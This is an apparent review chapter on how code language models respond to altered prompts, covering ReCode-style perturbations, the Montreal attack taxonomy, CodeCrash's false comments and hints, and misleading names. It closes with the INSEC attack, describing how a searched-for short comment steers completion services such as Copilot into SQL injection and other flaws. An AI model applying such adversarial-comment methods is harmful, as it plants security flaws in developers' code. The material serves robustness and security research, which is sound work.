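These drops look milder than CodeGen's, but Rabbi and colleagues averaged the results within each family instead of requiring a model to pass every kind of change. Dead code was more harmful than these averages show. With half the solution in the prompt, Magicoder solved 86% of the Java problems, but only 4% in all five versions with dead code. Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 77% to 3%. Both did somewhat better in C++, solving 12% to 13%.

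The researchers also counted how often a model solved at least three of the five versions. By that measure, altering docstrings lowered Magicoder's score by between 6% and 11%, and altering function names barely changed it. Most of the altered prompts did little harm, as in the worked example, and the large drops came from occasional failures. The models' answers also varied randomly, so part of the drop would have appeared even with identical prompts.

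Rabbi and colleagues' results do not consistently support their description of Java as the most resilient of the three languages and C++ as the most fragile. Qwen2.5-Coder lost far more in Java than in C++ when the docstring or function name changed, but more in C++ when the syntax or format changed. A firmer result is that the stricter tests lowered the models' scores but left the relative drops much the same, so ReCode's use of the original, weaker tests probably did not distort its robustness results much.

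They also tried having Magicoder correct the spelling and grammar of an altered docstring before writing the code. In JavaScript, this fixed 11.7% of cases on average and broke another 4.6%. The net gain was only about two percentage points in Java and C++. Correction helped with typos but not with synonyms or paraphrases that were already good English.

*Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of correction to train a model. The model cleans up a noisy prompt and writes 64 programs from the cleaned version, and the most common program structure among them becomes the target. Training then rewards the model for writing similar programs from the noisy prompt. The researchers report consistent gains on three benchmarks for models with 1.3 to 32 billion parameters. The method needs no tests or correct solutions, but without them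 it can reinforce a mistake that most of the 64 programs share.

### Newer models and longer task descriptions

Researchers still use ReCode's measures. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) applies Robust Pass to a system that translates C into Rust. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) uses all three to compare models that read text as tokens with models that read it as raw bytes. The gap between them was largest when the code's formatting changed.

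Larger models can also be fragile on HumanEval. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a full set of meaning-preserving changes lowered the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 37% to 16%, and the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 from 48% to 26%. Both starting scores are low for models of this size, so the way the test posed the problems may have contributed. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's score rose slightly under the same changes.

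HumanEval's problems may exaggerate the effect. Their descriptions average only 231 characters, so changing a single word can remove information that appears nowhere else. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) compared HumanEval with 1,055 competition problems from LiveCodeBench, whose descriptions also include input limits, the input format and worked examples. It tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, with three types of change: making the wording vaguer, adding typos and formatting errors, and deleting a requirement. Deleting a requirement goes further than anything in ReCode because it can change the task.

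On HumanEval, 40 programs went from wrong to right for every 100 that went from right to wrong. On LiveCodeBench, the two numbers were almost equal, so average accuracy hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to repetition in LiveCodeBench's longer descriptions, where an example or an input limit often supplies the same information as an unclear sentence. HumanEval has also been public for years, and Akli and colleagues cite an estimate that 8% to 18% of it overlaps with training data. A model that has memorised a problem may fail when the familiar wording changes.

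Some changes to the LiveCodeBench problems helped models solve them. In a problem about the shortest route through a set of cities, a model first used a wrong formula based on the longest single road. After the researchers deleted the line that gave the maximum length of a road, it used the correct formula, based on the longest path. They suspect that the limit, together with a warning about very large numbers, had led the model to the wrong formula. They found 69 problems on which changes consistently helped several models. Chance alone could produce equal numbers of gains and losses, but it is less likely to explain why several models improve on the same problem.

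## Attacks sorted by what they alter and how much: the Montreal study

ReCode groups its changes by the part of the prompt they alter, so a one-letter typo and a fully reworded sentence both count as docstring changes. Liu and colleagues, at Polytechnique Montréal, classified attacks on code models by the size of the change as well as the part it alters. They concluded from their tests that changes to single words do the most damage, but their data support this ranking only weakly.

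### Two scales

The first scale is the type of content altered, which can be code, the task description (the docstring's text) or a comment. The second is the size of the change, which can be a character, a word or a whole sentence (a statement, in code). Most of the examples below come from a function that returns the largest number so far at each point in a list.

| | Character | Word | Sentence or statement |
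|---|---|---|---|
| Code | `rolling_max` → `rolLing_Max` | `running_max` → `wrNLwMt6s5h` | a `for` loop → an equivalent `while` loop |
| Task description | "rolling" → "rollibg" | "generate" → "generate beget" | "a list of rolling maximum element" → "a list of rotating maximum elements" |
| Comment | "largest" → "lagrest" (not tested) | "largest" → "biggest" (not tested) | a new comment that has nothing to do with the code |

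The prompts in HumanEval and MBPP have no comments to alter, so the researchers inserted an unrelated comment or turned the docstring into comment lines. They counted both as sentence-level changes. The two comment examples marked "not tested" are invented to fill the grid.

The sentence-level change to the description came from translating it into German and back. This can alter the meaning. Here it turned "rolling maximum", a standard term for the largest value so far, into "rotating maximum", which is not a standard term for it.

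Sorting attacks by the size of the change comes from research on models that classify text. In *OpenAttack*, Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020) put 15 published attacks on such models into one toolkit and sorted them by whether they change characters, words or sentences. They also sorted the attacks by what the attacker can see: the model's gradients, its confidence scores, only its final answers, or nothing. Liu and colleagues kept the categories for size, dropped those for access and added ones for type of content.

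### How the researchers ran the tests

The researchers took 28 kinds of change from ReCode and six from OpenAttack. They applied these to every problem in HumanEval and MBPP, producing 38,692 altered prompts. As in ReCode, some prompts contained only the function's header and description, while others also included half of the solution.

Liu and colleagues tested six open models with at most about 8 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general model, and CodeLlama-7B, a model for code, had not been part of ReCode's tests. The other four were GPT-J, the smaller InCoder, and two versions of CodeGen with 2 billion parameters, one specialised in Python and one trained on several programming languages. They state that they altered each prompt once, whereas ReCode made five versions of each random change. With one version and one answer per prompt, Robust Pass is the share of altered prompts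 that the model solves.

Using OpenAttack's methods on code prompts was new, but the methods don't fit the task well. PWWS, for example, swaps words for synonyms, starting with the words that most affect a victim model's confidence in the right label, and DeepWordBug does something similar with characters. Like DAMP and ALERT, all six methods need a victim's gradients or confidence scores to guide the search, so they don't apply directly to models that write code. Liu and colleagues don't name the victim they used. If it was a text classifier, the code models received descriptions designed to fool a different kind of model, and the test measured how well those attacks transfer.

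The researchers chose the six methods for their high success rates. In Zeng and colleagues' own comparison, however, the six succeeded between 16% and 82% of the time against a model that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. TextFooler, which succeeded 90% of the time, was not among the six.

The researchers also read about 380 of the altered prompts to check whether they had kept their meaning. ReCode's changes generally preserved it and OpenAttack's sometimes damaged it, but the researchers give no percentage for either. In some prompts, DeepWordBug had replaced the letter "e" with a Cyrillic letter that looks the same to a person but changes the tokens the model receives.

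### Results by type of content

The table shows the median Robust Pass on HumanEval when the researchers altered the code.

| Model | Character | Word | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.6% | 61.6% | 65.2% |
| CodeGen-2B (Python) | 32.3% | 31.4% | 40.2% |
| CodeGen-2B (multilingual) | 20.1% | 19.5% | 23.8% |
| GPT-J | 18.3% | 14.6% | 19.5% |
| InCoder-1B | 12.2% | 11.3% | 15.9% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 11.3% | 11.0% | 15.2% |

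All six models scored highest with statement-level changes, and five scored lowest with word-level ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can use the surrounding code to recover from a typo or a rearranged statement, while a changed word alters the meaning of the code and the relationships within it.

When the Montreal researchers altered the task descriptions, scores on HumanEval hardly differed with the size of the change, so they compared Robust Drop, the relative loss from the original score. For the Python version of CodeGen, the median drop was 4.9% for sentence-level changes, 12.2% for character-level changes and 24.1% for word-level changes. Llama 3 showed the same order on MBPP, with drops of 0.5%, 4.6% and 24.1%.

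Liu and colleagues concluded that the models were less robust to changes in comments than to changes in code or descriptions. A single unrelated comment lowered the HumanEval scores of InCoder and the two CodeGen models by 40% to 59%, though it did not change Llama 3's. Turning the docstring into comments was generally less harmful.

### Do word-level changes hurt most?

Comparing Robust Pass across the levels of change is unfair because some prompts were easier than others. Llama 3 solved 57.9% of HumanEval from the ordinary prompts and about 66.5% with half the solution added. The study used the ordinary prompts for changes to a function's name and the easier ones for changes to its body. Five of the six statement-level changes were to the body, compared with half of the character-level and word-level changes, so the statement-level median would be higher even if none of the changes did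 any harm.

Among only the changes tested on the easier prompts, Llama 3's median is 65.2% for character changes, 64.6% for word changes and 65.9% for statement changes. The gap between word and statement changes is about two problems out of 164. Differences in set-up alone can shift a score by more than that. When Liu and colleagues repeated ReCode's back-translation test on the Python version of CodeGen, the model solved 25.0% of HumanEval, six problems more than the 21.3% Wang and colleagues had measured.

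Robust Drop should solve this problem because it compares each altered prompt with its own starting score. By that measure, word-level changes to code caused the largest median drop for four of the six models on HumanEval but only one on MBPP.

Medians also obscure the effect of the most harmful change in the study, adding dead code. It counts as a statement-level change, and it caused the largest drop of the 16 changes to code for every model on both problem sets.

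| Model | Drop from dead code, HumanEval | Drop from dead code, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 22% | 29% |
| CodeGen-2B (Python) | 36% | 90% |
| CodeGen-2B (multilingual) | 47% | 93% |
| GPT-J | 44% | 59% |
| InCoder-1B | 45% | 93% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 55% | 74% |

On HumanEval, the other five statement-level changes moved Llama 3's score by less than 3% in either direction, so the median drop is 0.9%. The mean drop is 4.1%, compared with 1.6% for word-level changes, which reverses the ranking by median. An attacker who can choose the change will choose the most damaging one, so the 22% drop matters more for security than either average.

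However, the 90% for CodeGen and the 29% for Llama 3 are not directly comparable. The Montreal study's MBPP figures for dead code in the two CodeGen models and InCoder are identical to those in ReCode, which required a model to solve all five versions of a prompt. Dead code lowered GPT-J's MBPP score by 59% in the Montreal study and by 95% under ReCode's stricter rule. The MBPP medians for the two CodeGen models and InCoder are also doubtful, because their MBPP results for tabs, split lines and empty lines match ReCode's results for *HumanEval*.

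The ranking also depends on debatable decisions about the size of each change. Changing the inflection of a function's name, as in `find_char_long` → `found_chars_long`, counts as statement-level, but doing the same to words in a docstring counts as word-level. A typo counts as word-level in a function's name and character-level in a docstring. If inflection changes in function names are counted as word-level instead, Llama 3's median drop on HumanEval becomes 0.9% at all three sizes.

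The results for task descriptions have a different problem. Under OpenAttack's three word-level attacks, the Python version of CodeGen still solved 21% to 23% of HumanEval, but Liu and colleagues report drops of 43% to 49%. Those drops match only a starting score of 40.9%, which the model achieved with half the solution in the prompt. It scored 25.0% from the ordinary prompts, which makes the drops 7% to 17%. The researchers did use the score from ordinary prompts for Llama 3 under the same attacks. With this correction, CodeGen's median drop is 9.8% for character-level attacks, 7.3% for word-level attacks and 4.9% for sentence-level attacks, so word-level attacks no longer cause the largest drop.

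The same mismatch seems to explain most of the reported harm from comments. With an unrelated comment in the prompt, the Python version of CodeGen solved 40 of the 164 problems, one fewer than with the ordinary prompts. Measured against the ordinary prompts, its reported drop would shrink from 40% to about 2%. The drop would shrink from 59% to about 13% for the multilingual version, and from 52% to about 12% for InCoder. There is therefore little reason to think that comments did more harm than other changes.

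On MBPP, Llama 3's results depend more on which toolkit altered the description than on how much of it changed. All six OpenAttack methods lowered Llama 3's score by 40% to 46%, including the one that changed only characters. None of ReCode's changes to descriptions lowered it by more than 8%. The word-level group has three changes from each toolkit, so its median drop of 24.1% is the midpoint between the largest drop from ReCode's three and the smallest from OpenAttack's.

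It is also unclear why the six OpenAttack methods lowered scores so much on MBPP when they lowered Llama 3's score on HumanEval by at most about 3%. Some of the MBPP results suggest a fault in the test. Three of the methods left the Python version of CodeGen with the same result on all 974 problems, yet they cut the multilingual version's score by more than half. It is hard to see how the Python version could be unaffected if it had received the altered descriptions.

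Relative drops are unstable when a model solves few problems before the attack. CodeLlama solved only nine HumanEval problems from the ordinary prompts, so each problem it lost added 11 percentage points to the drop. With half the solution in the prompt, it solved 31 problems, and 92 when tabs replaced the spaces in the indentation. This improvement counts as a drop of (31 − 92) / 31, or −197%.

Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that CodeLlama is sensitive to tabs and spaces. But the score could also have tripled after the indentation changed because the model, or the software that processed its answers, handled the original prompt format badly. Either way, CodeLlama's low scores are poor evidence for the study's conclusion that a general model can be more robust than one built for code.

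The researchers also ran significance tests, and most of the differences were significant with large effects. But they made 15 comparisons on each problem set, which matches the number of pairs among six models. Comparing three sizes would take only three. The tests therefore seem to show that some models solve more altered prompts than others, but they don't support a ranking of sizes.

### What the grid leaves out

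Neither scale covers what the attacker wants or can see, so an accidental typo and one found by an attacker's search fall in the same cell. The grid also has no category for attacks meant to produce working code with a security flaw. Liu and colleagues include that goal in their threat model, but they scored every answer with unit tests, which can miss such flaws.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to how misleading it is. An unrelated comment and a false comment about what the code does would both be sentence-level changes, but only the second gives false information that could lead the model to write wrong code. The researchers describe a third scale, based on how far a new name departs from the old meaning. Changing capital letters is low impact, substituting a synonym is medium, and substituting nonsense is high. But they did not group their results by this scale, and it has no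 level for a name that makes sense but is false.

Later researchers still sort changes by size, into changes to characters, words and sentences. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) uses these levels to test whether step-by-step reasoning makes code models more robust, and *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) uses them to organise altered training data. Paul and colleagues point out that earlier studies of reworded programming requests all relied on overall measures such as attack success rate. Such measures can hide the fact that one change does most of the harm, as dead code did in the Montreal study.

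The study's models are also far weaker than those now in use, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the leading commercial models of the time. Llama 3, the strongest of the six, was fairly stable when the code changed. Apart from inserting dead code, no change lowered its HumanEval score by more than about 4%.

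## Misleading names and comments: the CodeCrash tests

The Montreal researchers tested unrelated comments but not false ones. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models what programs would return when the code contained false comments, false printed messages or false hints about the result. When the models had to answer immediately, false comments lowered accuracy by an average of 13 percentage points. Removing every meaningful name and cluttering the code with useless statements lowered it by about as much.

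### Predicting an output

A model that writes a program can fail because it misunderstood the request, or succeed by recalling a familiar solution without making much use of the code in the prompt. Asking the model to predict a program's output largely avoids both problems. The prompt contains the program and its input, so there is only one right answer, which researchers can find by running the program. A new name or comment doesn't change that answer, so a model that follows the computation should still get it right. However, a model may understand what a program does and still make a mistake in a long calculation.

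Lam and colleagues used 1,279 questions. Of these, 800 came from CRUXEval, a set of short Python functions, all named `f`, that Code Llama wrote. The other 479 came from LiveCodeBench and used 85 solutions that people had submitted to the programming site LeetCode. These programs are more complex and have meaningful names. The researchers removed any existing comments from each program, made one of seven changes, and ran it to check that it still worked.

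The table shows the changes applied to `sum_even`, a function that adds up the even numbers in a list and returns 6 for [1, 2, 4].

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Meaningless names | `sum_even` → `f`, `total` → `Var_3` |
| Roundabout conditions | `if n % 2 == 0` → `if (lambda: n % 2 == 0)()` |
| Useless code | `while False: temp = numbers`, or an endless loop in a function that nothing calls |
| All three together | the changes above in one program |
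| False comments | `total += n  # This line has no effect on the result` |
| False printed messages | `print("The loop below never changes total")` |
| False hint | `return total  # The return value is 7` |

GPT-4o wrote the false comments to be general enough to fit many programs, and the researchers manually selected which ones to use. The printed messages had similar content. For the hints, GPT-4o made up a plausible wrong result for each program.

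### Results with and without step-by-step reasoning

The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and versions of Gemini, Llama and Qwen. They first answered immediately, then repeated four of the tests, this time working through the program step by step before answering. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench | Both sets | Both sets, step by step |
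|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless names | 2.4 | 8.2 | 4.6 | not tested |
| Roundabout conditions | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | not tested |
| Useless code | 8.0 | 3.9 | 6.5 | not tested |
| All three together | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.0 | 10.7 |
| False comments | 12.0 | 16.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| False printed messages | 12.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| False hint | 7.1 | 17.8 | 11.1 | 4.6 |

Removing names barely lowered scores on CRUXEval, where the function names were already meaningless, so the 8.2-point drop on LiveCodeBench better reflects how much the models relied on names. Models also varied widely around the averages. On LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7 points to false comments and 32 to false hints, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 34 to comments and 13 to hints. Larger models were usually more robust than smaller ones from the same family, except among the Gemini models.

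The published version of *CodeCrash* reports an average drop in accuracy of 23.2% without step-by-step reasoning and 13.8% with it. These are relative drops, and the three structural changes together make up half the weight of the average. Reasoning also raised average accuracy on the unaltered programs from 57% to 78%, so the same loss in percentage points counts as a smaller relative drop. Measured in percentage points, reasoning helped greatly against false hints and modestly against false comments, but printed messages did slightly more harm with reasoning than without it.

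Models often copied the printed messages into their reasoning and treated them as facts about the program. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B correctly counted the letters in a string but answered with an empty list because a printed message had described the result that way. The length limit may also have contributed, since the researchers discarded answers over 2,000 tokens and writing out every printed message makes an answer longer.

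CodeCrash also tested the reverse task, in which models are given the output and must find an input that produces it. False comments slightly raised accuracy when models answered immediately. Several inputs can be correct, and a comment that dismisses part of the code as irrelevant can lead a model to a simple input that avoids that part. GPT-4o solved one problem this way after getting it wrong without the comments. A higher score after a change therefore doesn't always mean that the model understood the code better.

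### Models trained to reason

Lam and colleagues gave the same programs to three models trained to reason at length before answering (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B). The three structural changes together lowered these models' scores by less than 2 points, so they could follow a messy program. False hints affected the models very differently. The table shows the results on LiveCodeBench, with o3-mini at two settings for how much it reasons.

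| Model | Correct, unaltered | Correct with a false hint | Average tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | 79.3% | 240 → 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 71.6% | 1,084 → 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 906 → 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | 97.9% | 1,518 → 3,713 |

Over both sets of programs, the increase in reasoning ranged from 1.4 to 3.5 times, though Lam and colleagues describe it as two- to threefold. More reasoning did not reliably protect a model. DeepSeek-R1 used the extra tokens to reject nearly all the hints, but o3-mini lost more accuracy at high effort than at low.

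On 4 of the 479 questions, QwQ-32B reasoned for more than 32,000 tokens. In one of them, the right answer was −1 and the hint was 12. The model worked out −1 several times, but after its reasoning turned to the hint, it began to treat that answer as possibly wrong. It then looked for numbers in the input that added up to 12, and finally repeated "Hmm" more than 12,000 times. Lam and colleagues call this reasoning collapse. It was rare and hardly affected the model's accuracy, but it could be expensive for users who pay per token.

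### Do wrong answers follow the misleading name?

A model's accuracy can fall because it relies on the misleading text or because the change confuses it, and the accuracy score alone does not show which happened. Shen and colleagues, whose study of misleading names also covered code completion, tested this by giving models a renamed program and two descriptions. One described the program correctly, and the other described the unrelated program that the new names came from.

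With the original names, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 chose the correct description about 99% of the time. Replacing the names with meaningless placeholders made almost no difference. With names from the other program, they were right 73% to 79% of the time, and GPT-3.5 fell to 52%, about the same as guessing. Every error in a two-way choice favours the other program, so the effect of misleading names has to be judged against the placeholder results. The three stronger models could recognise the program without useful names, but misleading names changed some of their answers. They still followed the code rather than the names in most cases.

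Summaries in the models' own words also moved towards the other program. They resembled its description more than they resembled a random one, though they were still closer to the correct description. But Shen and colleagues scored these summaries by the words they shared with a reference, which is a weak test of understanding. GPT-3.5's summaries scored 15.0 for programs with every token shuffled, but only 12.8 for intact programs with misleading names. A model can evidently score fairly well by picking up relevant words from code that no longer makes sense.

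Replacing one function name lowered the quality of summaries more than replacing a parameter or a local variable, even though function names appeared only about once per program. This is unsurprising, since a function's name often summarizes what the function does.

### Comparison with human readers

People also use names to understand code. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared seven models with 50 computer science students from an earlier experiment. Both groups predicted the outputs of 20 short Python and JavaScript functions with original names, meaningless names, misleading names or rearranged control flow. In the rearranged versions, a program jumps between small blocks of code instead of running in its usual order. A final version combined rearranged control flow with meaningless names.

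| Reader | Original | Meaningless names | Misleading names | Rearranged flow | Rearranged flow and meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% | 34.2% | 31.1% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% | 33.0% |

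Misleading names lowered the scores of the two best models by 11 to 12 points, but lowered the students' overall score by only about 2. Meaningless names hardly affected the models or the students. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern.

The most experienced students did better with misleading names, which the researchers attribute to paying more attention to the code's structure. But their 55.6% score seems to come from just 15 correct answers out of 27, so the improvement could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that no model showed the same pattern. DeepSeek-Coder did improve, from 9.4% to 13.4%, but it got too few answers right for this to mean much. All seven models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and five solved less than a quarter of the problems in any version, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best current models.

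Le, Nguyen and Nguyen also looked for confident errors, using 50 other programs and nine models. They measured confidence by the probabilities a model gave to the tokens in its response, and counted a wrong answer as confident if the model's confidence was at least one standard deviation above its average for that test condition. Confident errors made up 10% of answers (8 of 80) where the new names were furthest from the original meanings and the model's output was most uncertain, and 5% (10 of 202) where both measures were low. The difference is based on few cases.

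Compared with meaningless names, misleading names raised confidence in wrong answers on 24 of the 50 programs and lowered it on 26, so they did not generally make wrong answers more confident. When the models answered correctly, misleading names did not lengthen their reasoning either. But in *CodeCrash*, a false hint about the result often doubled the length of the reasoning. One possible reason is that a model can check a stated result against its own calculation and notice the conflict, but has nothing as definite to check in a misleading variable name.

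### Trusting the text or failing to follow the code

One explanation for these results is that models treat names and comments as evidence, which they usually are. Another is that models often cannot follow the computation and rely on whatever words are available. If a model can follow the code but relies too much on the text, meaningless names should do little harm, false text should shift its answers in a particular direction, and a warning should help. If it can't follow the code, complicated structure should also cause errors, even without false text.

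The tests with two descriptions support the first explanation, and so do some of the models' written calculations. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly traced a program to the result 4, but then gave its final answer as 3, the number in the false hint. Shen and colleagues' test on variable types, where renaming hardly mattered, also fits this explanation.

Models also failed on programs that contained no false text. In a program with meaningless names and useless code, DeepSeek-V3 misread an important line as part of a loop that never ran, and so got the wrong result. The three structural changes together lowered accuracy by 14 points without adding any false statements, so too much trust in comments doesn't easily explain the drop.

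Lam and colleagues warned three models to ignore comments and anything else that was not code, with mixed results. The table shows the models' accuracy on LiveCodeBench when the code contained false comments.

| Model and method | No comments | False comments | False comments and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, immediate answer | 67.8% | 39.7% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 92.1% | 70.2% | 82.1% |
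| GPT-4o, immediate answer | 64.5% | 45.7% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 94.4% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, immediate answer | 54.9% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, step by step | 90.4% | 85.4% | 86.0% |

The warning barely helped when a model had to answer at once. When models reasoned step by step, the warning recovered about half of DeepSeek-V3's lost performance, but less for the other two. Shen and colleagues also narrowed the gap, but did not close it, by warning models about altered names and having them replace the names with placeholders first. Training smaller models on code with placeholders reduced the harm from misleading names, but made their summaries of ordinary code worse.

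Both explanations therefore seem partly right, and they may be connected. A model that has to answer immediately has little chance to trace the program, so the surrounding text influences its answer more. Step-by-step reasoning gives the model a calculation to compare with the text, which would explain why reasoning helped so much against false hints. But some models finished the calculation correctly and then discarded the result, which this would not explain.

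A better test would begin with programs that a model gets right every time with placeholder names, to rule out an inability to follow the code as the cause of later errors. Researchers would then add a false hint and count how often the wrong answers matched the hinted value. Frequent matches would mean that the model relied on the hint too much, while scattered answers would probably mean that the added text had disrupted the calculation. Adding true or neutral comments to the same programs would show how much of the harm comes from extra text of any kind. None of the seven changes in *CodeCrash* does this.

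### From reading code to writing it

Results on predicting outputs do not carry over directly to code generation. The code determines the output, but when a model has to complete a function, the name may be the best available evidence of what the user wants. In one example, Shen and colleagues took a function that calculates how far numbers lie from their average, renamed it `even_odd_count`, and gave GPT-3.5 the first part of its code. The model went on to count even and odd numbers. This was wrong according to the original unit tests, but a programmer who found a half-finished function with that name might well do the same.

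In *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) tested how distracting text affects models' ability to write code. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite 100 LeetCode problems as stories or games, change their subject (an array of integers might become daily revenue), or add constraints meant to be irrelevant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 90% of the original problems. Its reported score fell to 63% on the stories and 36% when the subject changed, a drop of 54 points, although the abstract gives the largest drop as 42. Gemini 2.5 Flash never fell more than about 5 points below its original 95%, and eight of the nine models seemed to do better when the problem was a story.

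These gains are doubtful because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its breakdown by difficulty implies that Claude solved 41 of the 100 story problems rather than 63%, and that only two of the nine models improved on the stories, by 2 or 3 points. The main results also include scores such as 47.89%, which are impossible if a model answers each of 100 problems once and every answer is either right or wrong. The paper may therefore have scored the original and rewritten problems differently. Claude's large drop appears in both sets of figures, but the reported benefit of stories mostly disappears in the breakdown by difficulty.

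Some rewrites also changed the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how well each kind of rewrite preserved the original logic on a scale from 1 to 10, and gave added constraints an average of 3.8. One such constraint, that the input is a palindrome, could justify a different program. In another test, Roh and colleagues reversed the goal of each problem, for instance from finding a maximum to finding a minimum, but many of the unit tests still expected the original answers, so a model that solved the new problem correctly could fail.

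Shen and colleagues' completion test is still the best evidence that misleading text affects how models write code, although a description of the task might have corrected the false impression created by the names. A coding agent can run a program instead of predicting its output, which should expose many false comments about results. Running the program helps less against text that affects where the agent looks or what it writes, such as decoy code in a repository or a comment optimised to produce insecure code.

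## A comment that makes code completion insecure: INSEC

The false comments in *CodeCrash* made models give wrong answers, which ordinary tests can catch. A security flaw is harder to notice because the code still works. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) presents INSEC, an attack that searches for comments that make a completion service write code with such flaws. INSEC raised the share of insecure completions by about 50 percentage points on the systems tested, including GitHub Copilot.

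### Working code with a flaw in it

A completion service receives the code before and after a gap and suggests what to put in it. Many gaps have both a safe and an unsafe solution. Either of these lines, for example, looks up a ticket in a database:

```python
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE id = ?", (ticket_id,))
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE id = '{}'".format(ticket_id))
```

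Both lines return the same record for an ordinary ticket number. The first sends the number separately from the command. The second pastes whatever the user typed into the command, so an intruder can type text that changes what the database does. This flaw is called SQL injection and has an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard list of types of software flaw. In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct suggested the safe form until INSEC added its comment, then the unsafe one.

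INSEC is a black-box attack in which the attacker can change the text sent to the service but doesn't even know the model's tokenizer. It inserts one short comment above the line with the gap. The attacker prepares this comment in advance for a chosen type of flaw and adds it to every request, whether or not the code is related to security. The attacker therefore doesn't have to work out which requests are relevant, and the attack barely slows the service down.

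### Why the attacker needs two scores

Jenko and colleagues measure the harm by the vulnerability rate. They take N tasks that have both safe and unsafe solutions, sample many completions for each, and average the insecure share:

vulnerability rate = (1/N) · Σ (insecure completions for task i / all completions for task i).

If a service completes four tasks 100 times each, and 90, 80, 70 and 20 of the completions are insecure, the rate is 65%.

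The second score compares how well the service handles ordinary tasks with and without the attack. If G is the original service and G′ is the same service with the comment added, then

pass ratio@k = pass@k(G′) / pass@k(G).

A fall in pass@1 from 60% to 54% gives a ratio of 90%.

The attacker wants a high vulnerability rate and a pass ratio close to 100%. A comment that made ordinary completions worse would soon make the user suspicious, and developers are unlikely to keep code that fails. When the researchers put the comment at the start of the line being completed, 75% of the completions from StarCoder-3B, a small open model, were insecure, but the pass ratio was only 9%.

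However, the researchers looked for security flaws in one set of tasks and ran unit tests on another, so the two scores don't show how many of the insecure completions worked.

### Searching without gradients

INSEC samples completions and counts the insecure ones because it lacks the confidence scores that guided ALERT. Sampling takes many requests, but the attacker has to do it only once for each type of flaw.

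The search starts with a pool of candidate comments. Some are random, while others point the model towards the unsafe solution or falsely suggest that the code already handles the danger. The attacker tries each candidate on a few security-sensitive tasks, keeps the best 20, and makes a copy of each with some tokens replaced at random. The attacker then picks the best 20 from the old and new candidates for the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, the attacker tests the remaining candidates on fresh tasks and keeps the best one.

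The search rewards only insecure completions. INSEC relies on a short comment to preserve the code's correctness. In most of the main tests, the comment was five tokens long.

A search covering one type of flaw cost at most $5.80 for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. For the open models, it took about six hours on a GPU, at an estimated cost of $6 to $12.

### Results on five open models and two commercial services

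The researchers covered 16 CWEs in five programming languages, with 12 tasks for each CWE. They used four tasks for the search, four for choosing settings and four for the final test, so the results for each CWE come from only four tasks. They sampled 100 completions per task and checked them with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known kinds of flaw. In a manual check of 50 samples, 98% of the flaws it reported were real. To measure correctness, they removed one line from each HumanEval solution and had the service fill it in.

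The first version of the study, *Practical Attacks against Black-box Code Completion Engines* (Jenko, He and colleagues, 2024), gives exact figures for four of the systems.

| System | Insecure, no attack | Insecure, with INSEC | Pass ratio@1 | Pass ratio@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3B | 14% | 74% | 78% | 97% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 24% | 76% | 90% | 99% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct | 17% | 73% | 101% | 100% |
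| GitHub Copilot | 16% | 67% | 96% | 100% |

The averages combine very different results. The next table shows some of the flaws for CodeLlama.

| Flaw | Language | No attack | With INSEC | Pass ratio@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption | Go | 2% | 100% | 91% |
| Command injection | Ruby | 0% | 92% | 60% |
| SQL injection | Python | 3% | 70% | 94% |
| Buffer of the wrong size | C/C++ | 6% | 10% | 100% |
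| Cross-site scripting | JavaScript | 98% | 96% | 94% |

Three of the 16 flaws appeared in at least 84% of CodeLlama's completions without any attack, which left little room for an increase. For the other 13, the attack raised the average rate from 8% to 72%. Correctness dropped a lot for a few flaws and hardly at all for the rest.

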